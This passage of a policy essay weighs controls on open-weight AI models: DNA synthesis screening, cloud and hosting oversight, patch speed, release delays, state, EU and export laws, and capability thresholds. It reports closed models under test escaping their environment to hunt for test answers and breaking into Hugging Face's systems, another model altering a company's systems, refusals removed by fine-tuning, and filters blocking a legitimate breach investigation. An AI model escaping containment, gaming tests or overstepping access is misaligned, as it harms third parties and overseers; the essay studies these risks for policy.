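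The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, committed ministers to decide within a year whether to turn the guidance into law. A month later, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers verify that customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The article also notes that what Britain can achieve alone is limited, because buyers can order from other countries.

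*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules on who may sell to American buyers could spread screening around the world without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, which won't want to lose those buyers, but the rules won't affect a small foreign supplier that sells only in its own region.

Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. The public list of approved suppliers in the US policy could make that harder, though honest buyers need the list to comply. The 80% goal also counts companies, not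 sales. If the suppliers that didn't screen were all tiny, nearly all the DNA sold would be screened, but an attacker could still buy from one of them and wouldn't need much.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company. The US policy therefore requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

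The policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. As with published weights, a rule on new machines can't change the ones people already own. The problem is less serious with machines, because nobody can copy them for free, and they wear out and need supplies. Regulators could also monitor sales of those supplies.

### AI-redesigned proteins

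Screening software has mostly recognised dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. An AI design tool can propose a protein that might do the same thing as a natural one but has a quite different sequence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft tested four screening programs on such designs. Working only on computers, the team used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants.

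Some of the programs missed many of the variants. The team reported this to the software suppliers before publishing, and most of them updated their products. After the updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

The remaining 3% is the share of variants that escaped detection, not an attacker's chance of getting a weapon. Nobody made the proteins, so some of those variants might not work. An attacker would also have to pass the customer check and do the laboratory work. But an attacker needs only one variant that works, and the 97% applies to updated software, so a supplier still running an old version would catch fewer.

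Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a follow-up test of the updated programs on short pieces of the redesigned sequences, which are harder to recognise. Two of the four programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The minimum length in the new US policy is also 50 nucleotides, which existing software can handle. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods, because design tools will keep improving.

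Developers could mark AI-generated designs so that suppliers can recognise them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's trial system for putting a hidden watermark into AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. A watermark could help a supplier trace a design to the tool and perhaps to the user. Watermarks are less useful with open-weight design tools, because people who run a tool themselves can skip the watermarking step. A missing watermark would therefore prove nothing, though a valid one might let an honest customer's order through faster.

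An employee may also dismiss the software's correct warning, particularly if most warnings are false alarms. NIST plans to test suppliers as well as their software, and those results should be a better measure of real protection than the 97% figure.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider could check its customers much as a DNA supplier does. It could confirm a customer's identity and ask more questions of someone who wanted a lot of computing power.

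How much a provider sees after that depends on what it rents out. If the customer uses a model the provider runs, every request and answer passes through the provider's software, which can look for signs of an attack. If the customer rents a bare machine and installs a model on it, the provider normally sees only the account, the payments, the amount of computing and the network traffic. Most providers promise not to inspect their customers' data, and some machines encrypt the data so that the provider can't read it. Hospitals and banks would be reluctant to use the cloud without such promises.

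Even this limited information is useful once an attack has begun. If a rented machine attacks a company's network, the company can trace the machine's address to the provider, which can close the account and give the police the name on the account. Preparation is much harder to notice. Each successful Firefox attack in Epoch AI's study used about $1,000 of computing, which looks like a small firm's ordinary bill.

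Rules aimed at very large customers would miss most misuse of open-weight models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained very large AI models. The reporting duty rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, and the proposal does not seem to have become a binding rule. It could have revealed a foreign company building a powerful new model. Someone fine-tuning an existing model for a few hundred dollars would have been far below the reporting threshold, though the identity check would still have given the police a lead. American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies serve a different purpose.

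Checking customers' identities is useful partly because their activity often doesn't show whether they are attackers. Ament and colleagues say that only their description of the task distinguished what they did with GLM-5.3 from the actions of a real attacker. If the companies serving the model had checked their customers, they could have let a known research group continue and questioned an anonymous account doing the same thing. Such a check would fail when criminals hijack an honest customer's account, as they have reportedly done to run open-weight models.

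### Privately owned machines

None of this applies to people who own the hardware. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that in early 2025, sellers on criminal forums were already offering AI models built for hacking and designed to run on private machines.

A top gaming card cost $2,000 when it went on sale in 2025, so a gang could buy the ten or so it needs to run GLM-5.3 for about $20,000, plus the computers to hold them. The seller might notice an unusual order, but plenty of video studios and small AI firms buy the same equipment. The gang could then use it for any number of attacks without needing further permission, whereas a person who orders DNA faces a new check with every order.

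A government could require chips to report where they are or what they are doing. This might be practical for the expensive chips in data centres, but millions of gaming cards are already in people's homes.

### Sites that distribute models

A site such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how they describe it and how often people download it. It can also examine the files, which a cloud provider usually can't do with a customer's data. For example, it could test whether each popular model still refuses a standard set of harmful requests. This would catch altered copies whose uploaders don't disclose the changes. Testing every upload would be expensive, but the site could start with the few thousand models that account for most downloads.

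The law gives sites that host AI models little reason to remove those that don't refuse harmful requests. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal material and to deal with those reports. But a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests isn't generally illegal, so a host that receives a complaint about one may not have to remove it. A clearer rule would specify which models sites must take down, and exempt researchers who need such models to test defences.

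Sites could instead check who downloads a model. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to log in and request access. This works as long as every approved user keeps the files private. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. This is less of a problem for DNA companies, because a customer can't post a physical piece of DNA online for others to download.

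De Gregorio suggests a compromise in which most of a model is open, but customers must identify themselves to use the parts most useful for attacks. He admits this is technically difficult. A good programming model has no separate part for hacking that a developer could withhold.

### Faster updates and early access

Since suppliers can't reliably keep capable models from criminals, computer security depends more on how well the targets are protected. Before open-weight models catch up with new closed ones, developers can give defenders early access to the closed models, and software makers can distribute the resulting repairs faster.

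Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give defenders early access to AI models. Defenders who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 had nearly five months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which is about as good at building exploits. Volunteers who maintain small open-source programs may benefit least, because they can receive more reports of flaws than they have time to handle.

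Repairs create their own risk, because a published fix can point attackers to the flaw. The safest course is to install fixes as soon as possible after they are published. Google cut Chrome's average patch gap from 35 days to about 15, then moved its security updates from every two weeks to every week in 2023. Mozilla now updates Firefox weekly too.

Suppose that fixes become public at random times between releases, that an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack, and that everyone installs each release immediately. With a release every four weeks, users would be exposed for an average of 12 days per fix. Weekly releases would reduce this to less than two days. Daily releases would eliminate it, unless the attacker came to need less than a day.

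Attackers may well need less than two days. GLM-5.3's quickest success against Firefox took less than that, and Firefox was already updating about once a week. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and move them faster from test versions to the public one. Open-source projects that do this would give up some of the public review that helps them catch mistakes.

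Keeping the code private doesn't solve the problem either. Ament and colleagues cite Anthropic's demonstration that Mythos could analyze the compiled program to work out what a Windows update had fixed. They haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow. Once an update is out, protection depends mainly on how soon people install it.

### Organisations that update slowly

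A browser on a home computer usually updates itself. Many organisations take much longer to install updates, because they have to find every affected machine and check that the update won't break anything. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after fixes became available to repair half of the flaws criminals were known to be using.

That is slow compared with the lead that early access provides. If organisations kept repairing these flaws at the same rate, about a sixth would still be open after the nearly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If the software maker had taken two of those months to produce the fix, about a third would still be open. These shares could be lower for the most alarming flaws, since security teams deal with those first.

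The WannaCry attack shows how much harm can follow when organisations are slow to update their software. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, and two months later WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files, spread around the world. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected organisations had been running Windows systems that were either unpatched or too old to receive normal updates. The attackers didn't need AI, but an open-weight model that turned fixes into attacks within a day or two would leave such organisations much less time to protect themselves.

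Telling hospitals to install updates faster is not enough, because a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a change to a scanner and can't simply switch the scanner off in the meantime. Rushed updates can also do harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Old equipment is often safer on a separate part of the network, where a break-in can't spread, with backups that an attacker can't reach.

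Governments can make manufacturers share the burden of preventing cyberattacks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of most connected products to provide security updates from December 2027, generally for at least five years. Regulators can find manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to comply because they could lose sales. The rule can therefore reduce attacks even by people who ignore the law. It won't help with equipment that is already out of support.

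### Few suppliers or many

Checks on suppliers are more promising for biology than for hacking. Someone who wants synthetic DNA has to get it from a fairly small number of companies or own a specialised machine, and needs more DNA for each new design. Computing suppliers are easier to avoid. A criminal can rent computers from thousands of companies, hijack somebody else's account or use a private machine, and can send an attack anywhere without shipping anything. Customer checks by cloud providers are still worth having because they catch careless criminals and help the police, but most of the protection has to come from defending targets better.

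Defences against biological attacks are also necessary, because some attacks would bypass the DNA companies. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in an epidemic whatever its cause. In Britain, 18 hospital sites now use genetic tests that identify serious lung infections in an average of seven hours, instead of the usual two or three days. The tests could also detect an unfamiliar disease sooner.

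People are much harder to protect than software. Mozilla can send a fix to 200 million Firefox users within a week of finishing it. The UK government's target for developing a vaccine against a new disease is 100 days, and people would then still need to be vaccinated. A dangerous DNA order that screening misses could therefore do far more damage than a missed software update before anyone could respond. This is a strong reason to extend screening to every supplier and every buyer.

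## What can controls on the release of weights do?

Release controls apply while the developer still holds every copy of a model's weights. DNA companies can refuse orders and software makers can repair flaws, but neither can change what a model can do once it is published. Release controls range from a published risk assessment to a legal ban. As of early December 2026, American and European laws mostly require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report risks, and let them decide whether to publish the weights.

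### From a published assessment to a ban

| Control | What it can prevent | Who can enforce it | If it comes after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessment | Careless releases and unsupported claims of safety | A regulator, if the law requires one | It can still warn defenders |
| Malicious fine-tuning test | Releases that rely on refusals an attacker can remove | The developer, or an outside tester with early access | It shows which defences need work |
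| Delayed or staged release | Misuse of private copies during the delay | The developer, or a regulator that sets a waiting period | There is nothing left to delay |
| Access for vetted users only | Anonymous and casual misuse, until a copy leaks | The developer or the site that holds the files | It protects only later versions |
| Ban above a capability threshold | Publication by developers the law can reach | Regulators and courts | It can only make copies harder to find |

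A published assessment makes a careless release harder to defend, though it doesn't prevent one. The developer has to write down what the model can do and why that is acceptable, and outsiders can look for mistakes. Where no law requires an assessment, a developer can skip it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of Llama 4, then its most advanced models, without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

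Malicious fine-tuning tests, such as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, show what an attacker could get from the weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to also test other kinds of tampering, including editing the weights directly and merging them with another model's, and to repeat the relevant tests after any major change to a model's training, its tools or how people access it. A company that has run a closed model for a year without serious trouble can't treat that record as evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because the record depended partly on filters and account checks. A government could require these tests, but it could check the results properly only if its own testers got the weights before their release.

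Delaying the release of weights is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can protect people from a disease. A required delay is also easy to enforce against a company in the regulator's jurisdiction, since anyone can see whether the company has released the weights early.

Giving the weights only to vetted users keeps more of the benefits of openness. Özcan and colleagues suggest following the example of dbGaP and the UK Biobank, collections of genetic and health data that are open only to approved researchers. But one dishonest or careless user could leak the weights, as somebody did with Meta's first Llama model. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model on machines that someone else controls and never receive the weights. This makes a leak much less likely,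 but a hospital that used a sandbox would have to send its records to those machines.

Vetting also has to be fast, because a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait a week for approval. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach in 2026 because safeguards on leading American models prevented it from using them for that work.

Tse and colleagues combine these options into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, because the risk is acceptable even after outsiders have modified it. A yellow-zone model needs a staged release or restricted access. A red-zone model has crossed one of the red lines in an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and its release stops until someone has evaluated it again. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, others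 have to limit the damage, including hosting sites, DNA suppliers and network defenders.

The zones are recommendations, and only a government could turn the red one into a ban. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* for such a ban on models that fail a safety assessment. He rejects the objection that only criminals would then have the models, noting that governments ban guns despite the same argument. He argues that attackers would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that an American ban could cover both.

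This is too optimistic about stopping determined attackers, who can share files directly and run them on their own machines. But MacCarthy is right that a ban would make a dangerous model much less convenient to obtain, and some would-be attackers would give up. The gun comparison also works better before a model is published than after, because the police can seize a gun, but seizing one copy of a model leaves all the others.

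### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest public example of a developer delaying open weights over concerns about hacking. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws at their maintainers' request. It acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

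The company seems to have done roughly what it promised. The partners got the model first, then other customers got access through Z.ai's own service, and the weights were public by early September. Tse and colleagues present this as staged release working in practice. However, three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, and the framework doesn't report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

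In outside tests, Anthropic got past the published model's safeguards with simple methods at least 64% of the time, and the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Even if Z.ai strengthened the safeguards during the delay, they were still weak when the model was published.

The most informative tests also came too late to affect the release. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on 30 October. Governments can test a model before its release, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot delay publishing the weights.

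Two weeks was also too short for most defenders. In that time, at the rate Verizon measured, organisations would have fixed only about 16% of the flaws that criminals were known to be using. Fixing 80% would take more than four months, even if every software maker had a fix ready at the start. By Anthropic's measure, GLM-5.3 was a little over four months behind Mythos Preview, so delaying its release by that long would have roughly doubled the lag. Few companies would volunteer to wait that long while their competitors kept releasing models.

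The delay was still better than immediate publication. Some partners had time to use the model before criminals could, and Z.ai publicly accepted that hacking ability can be a reason to withhold weights. A longer delay would have been more useful if government testers had used it to test the model and Z.ai had agreed beforehand which results would stop the release.

### What American states require

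After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report whenever they make a new model of this size available to others. Under the law, making a model available includes letting people copy or modify it, so publishing weights counts. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

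Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't forbid them to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A company that had promised not to publish weights above a certain level of ability could therefore be fined for doing so. It could also change the promise, provided that it published the new version and its reasons.

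New York came closer to limiting release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to remove that provision and bring the law closer to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

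Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor could expose a company that skipped the tests it had promised, but a yearly audit may come months after the weights have been made public.

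All three are mainly disclosure laws, and none sets a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights closed. They also focus on the largest companies. A smaller developer can publish a model only a few months behind the best closed ones, and its customers and competitors may learn less about the risks than they would from a larger company.

### A federal review for closed models

The federal government considered restricting open weights in 2024 but decided to wait. In a July report requested by President Biden, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available. It advised the government to collect evidence of risk and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This was reasonable at the time, since the models of 2024 were far weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3.

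President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025, but his administration has since begun reviewing new models. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 4 August officials described the details to technology companies. The plan covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to people familiar with it (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The review is voluntary, but industry executives thought avoiding it would be risky.

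Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models could lose their exemption from review if their abilities improve sharply. It's hard to know what would count as a sharp improvement, because the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the White House still hadn't published it by mid-October, and it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

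MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense, and gives Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a security test, a set-up mistake let the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that the exemption would let Meta avoid the review by publishing. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta's closed models might not be powerful enough to need review either, which slightly weakens the example.

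The broader argument is persuasive. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a review before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing is pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards. He points out that people can remove some safeguards from closed models too, and nobody treats that as a reason not to require safeguards. A better answer is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed.

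Supporters of the exemption have a practical case, because small firms rely on open models. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned for these models after officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that another industry group, the Business Software Alliance, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access. But a 30-day review would end access only if it found something serious, so the benefits of open models are a better argument against a ban than against testing.

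Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a federal law for the leading AI companies. Its main measures are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures is specific to open weights. The waiting period limits how a company uses a model in its own research, so it would not by itself delay the publication of weights. The power to block training could stop a dangerous open-weight model from being built, but only if the law covered its developer. Amodei has separately rejected a ban on open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, which leaves open what he would do about one that failed an outside test.

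### Europe's duties and its open-source exemption

The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties did not affect them. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model. Open-source developers don't have to prepare these documents if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The exemption requires an open licence, so a model licensed only for research doesn't qualify.

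The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Whether or not the weights are open, the developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though that protection matters only until the developer publishes the weights.

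A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they define themselves. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the code concentrates on precautions beforehand and on warning the firms that will use the model. The French company Mistral, which publishes weights, reportedly committed to the code in 2025, while Meta refused to sign.

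Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. This is the closest that EU or American law comes to a general power over release, but the Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model, and a recall would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

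The Commission could sometimes act before a model's weights are released. A developer has to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, which may be months before release. Officials could then ask for test results, but they would have to move quickly. They would also have much less influence over a developer that did no business in Europe.

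### Export control and published weights

Export control is an older way to limit the spread of technology. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It can also require one before a company shares some technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export.

On 12 June 2026 the department used this power against two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. In a letter, it required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

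Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the department let approved companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. ICTbusiness reported in *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July, while Mythos 5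 was still limited to approved organisations.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model receive answers, not the model itself, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted people from all countries. According to the same essay, giving a foreign national the weights themselves would probably count as an export.

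Publishing a model's weights changes the legal position because, under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, export controls generally don't apply to unclassified software or technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including from a public website. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule that May. The department could therefore use export law, at least for a few weeks, against two models that Anthropic could monitor and switch off, but it would have had much less power over them if Anthropic had published their weights.

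This exception could also discourage careful releases, because developers can avoid licence paperwork by publishing their weights, which is riskier. Suppose a company gives its weights to 50 vetted laboratories, ten of them abroad. The department could require a licence for those ten because the weights haven't been published. If the company posts the same weights for everyone, the export rules no longer apply to them.

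The government could change the regulation, which already has exceptions for some published encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would be easy to write but harder to defend in court, because the US Constitution protects speech and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway.

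The nearest precedent is the dispute over encryption exports, which didn't settle whether export controls on code violate free speech. In 1999 an American appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules then in force were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Weights may be harder to defend as speech, because nobody reads a model's hundreds of billions of numbers, whereas programmers write source code partly for other people to read.

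*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, by Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still help, but "only at the right chokepoints". Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls are most likely to work on things that an attacker can't download, such as advanced chips, access to a hosted model and weights that are still private. A licence requirement might keep a foreign company from getting the chips to train a powerful model, or stop a developer from handing private weights to a foreign partner, but it would do little about a criminal who already has GLM-5.3.

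Even a successful control at the border would leave part of the problem. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who was receiving the weights, which would end open access, and would still do little about misuse inside the United States. Other countries can use the same tool. In October 2026 China announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights, according to the think tank CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

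### Who would set the threshold?

The June letter shows the risk of acting without an agreed threshold. The government never said publicly what level of ability or weakness in the safeguards had made Fable 5 too dangerous, so Anthropic couldn't show that the model was below that level, and other companies couldn't learn from the decision. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they use a clear and fair legal process based on technical facts. A ban on publishing weights would need such a process even more, because the developer would have to know the limit before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

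A threshold based on training computation is the easiest to apply, because the developer knows the figure early and it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tries to bring out the model's abilities. But it is a poor guide to danger. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per weight in use for each token of training text. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion weights at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although R1 was among the most capable open-weight models of early 2025. The EU can add models below its threshold to its list on other grounds, but officials have to notice them first.

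A threshold based on ability is closer to what matters, but ability is much harder to measure. Suppose a law banned publishing any model that scored more than 50% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's scores in outside tests ranged from about 4% to about 61%, depending on the settings and the number of attempts. The law would therefore have to specify who runs the test, what software they use and how many attempts the model gets. It would also have to require testing a version that the testers had fine-tuned for harm.

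The developer must not be free to choose which results count. On a test with a standard error of 2 points, a model whose true score is 2 points above the limit would score below it by chance in about 16% of runs. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model would pass about 40% of the time. A government laboratory could prevent this by running the test itself, and could keep some of the tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare a model for them.

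Legislators can decide what kind of harm to prevent, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, but they can't tell from a test score whether a model makes such an attack likely. They would need specialists to choose the tests and thresholds. Özcan and colleagues think government AI institutes are best placed to do this and to turn their findings into shared international standards. They also suggest that the institutes work with security and biosecurity agencies, which have classified information about threats. That would probably improve the tests, but outsiders would find it harder to check thresholds based on classified information. They already have this problem with OpenAI's criteria for High, which the company hasn't disclosed.

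Specialists may disagree about the risks. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and the other from RAND. Both found that a user still needed considerable expertise to create a biological threat. The National Academies focused on biological design tools and were fairly calm about them, while RAND examined language models and warned that they were approaching expert level. A regulator could have chosen quite different thresholds depending on which report it read. It would do better to set separate limits for language models and design tools and publish the reasons for each.

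Tse and colleagues would make the threshold depend partly on how well the society receiving a model can withstand misuse. This is sensible for a service that operates in one country, but much harder to apply to published weights, because every country receives them at once. A model might be tolerable in countries where hospitals install security updates quickly and DNA companies check their orders, but the developer can't publish it only there. A threshold meant to protect everyone has to be low enough for places with weak defences, which would also keep the weights from users in better-protected countries.

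If a regulator blocks a model that later proves harmless, users lose some months and the developer loses money, but the regulator can change its mind. It can't undo the release of a model that proves dangerous. When the tests are uncertain, a regulator should therefore refuse some models that fall slightly below the threshold. It should also set a date to reconsider each refusal, because defences improve and a model that was too dangerous to publish one year may be acceptable the next.

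## What would restricting open weights cost, and would it work while others publish?

A government that stops a company from publishing a model's weights keeps the model from honest users as well as criminals. That may be justified if it keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation, but it is hard to justify if a company in another country publishes an equally capable model a month later. In late 2026, the leading open-weight models come from China.

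### What honest users would lose

Open weights make customers less dependent on any one company. If a host raises its prices, the customer can move the same model to a cheaper host or to its own machines. Nobody else can switch the model off. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 because of the Commerce Department's letter, a firm running an open-weight model on its own hardware could keep using it.

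This independence matters most in countries with little computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the specialised chips AI needs. Most governments can't train a leading model, but they can download a small one and adapt it. Hosted models may become so cheap that few people need their own copy, since the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. But a ministry that relies on a foreign service still has to send its data abroad.

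If open weights were restricted, researchers could no longer test a model without asking its developer. Japan's AI Safety Institute could correct its misleading first result for GLM-5.3 because it controlled the settings, and anyone who doubts the second result can repeat the test. METR had to submit its account of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests to OpenAI for approval. Vetted access would preserve some of this research, though whoever vets the applicants could exclude critics.

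Restriction would also leave more power with a few companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories were already "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to remove their open competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Stout argues that a ban would protect a small group of American firms from competition and reward them for lobbying. Sacks and Stout are right that these firms would profit, which is a good reason for someone else to set the threshold, but that doesn't show the danger is imaginary.

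### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's own. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first gave the log to leading models through commercial services. The services' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

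The intruder turned out to be closed models that OpenAI was testing. They had escaped their test environment and were looking for the answers to the test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Closed models caused the damage in this case and then refused to help with the cleanup.

Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, although the teams would still have to send sensitive logs to another company. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so a rule that applied only to more capable models would still have allowed Hugging Face to use it.

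Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The two are probably thinking of different defenders. Unlike Hugging Face, a small hospital has no AI engineers or hardware of its own, so it benefits only if someone else turns the model into a product it can use.

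### The open letter

In July 2026 the performance of Kimi K3 alarmed Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The letter had 235 company signatures by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

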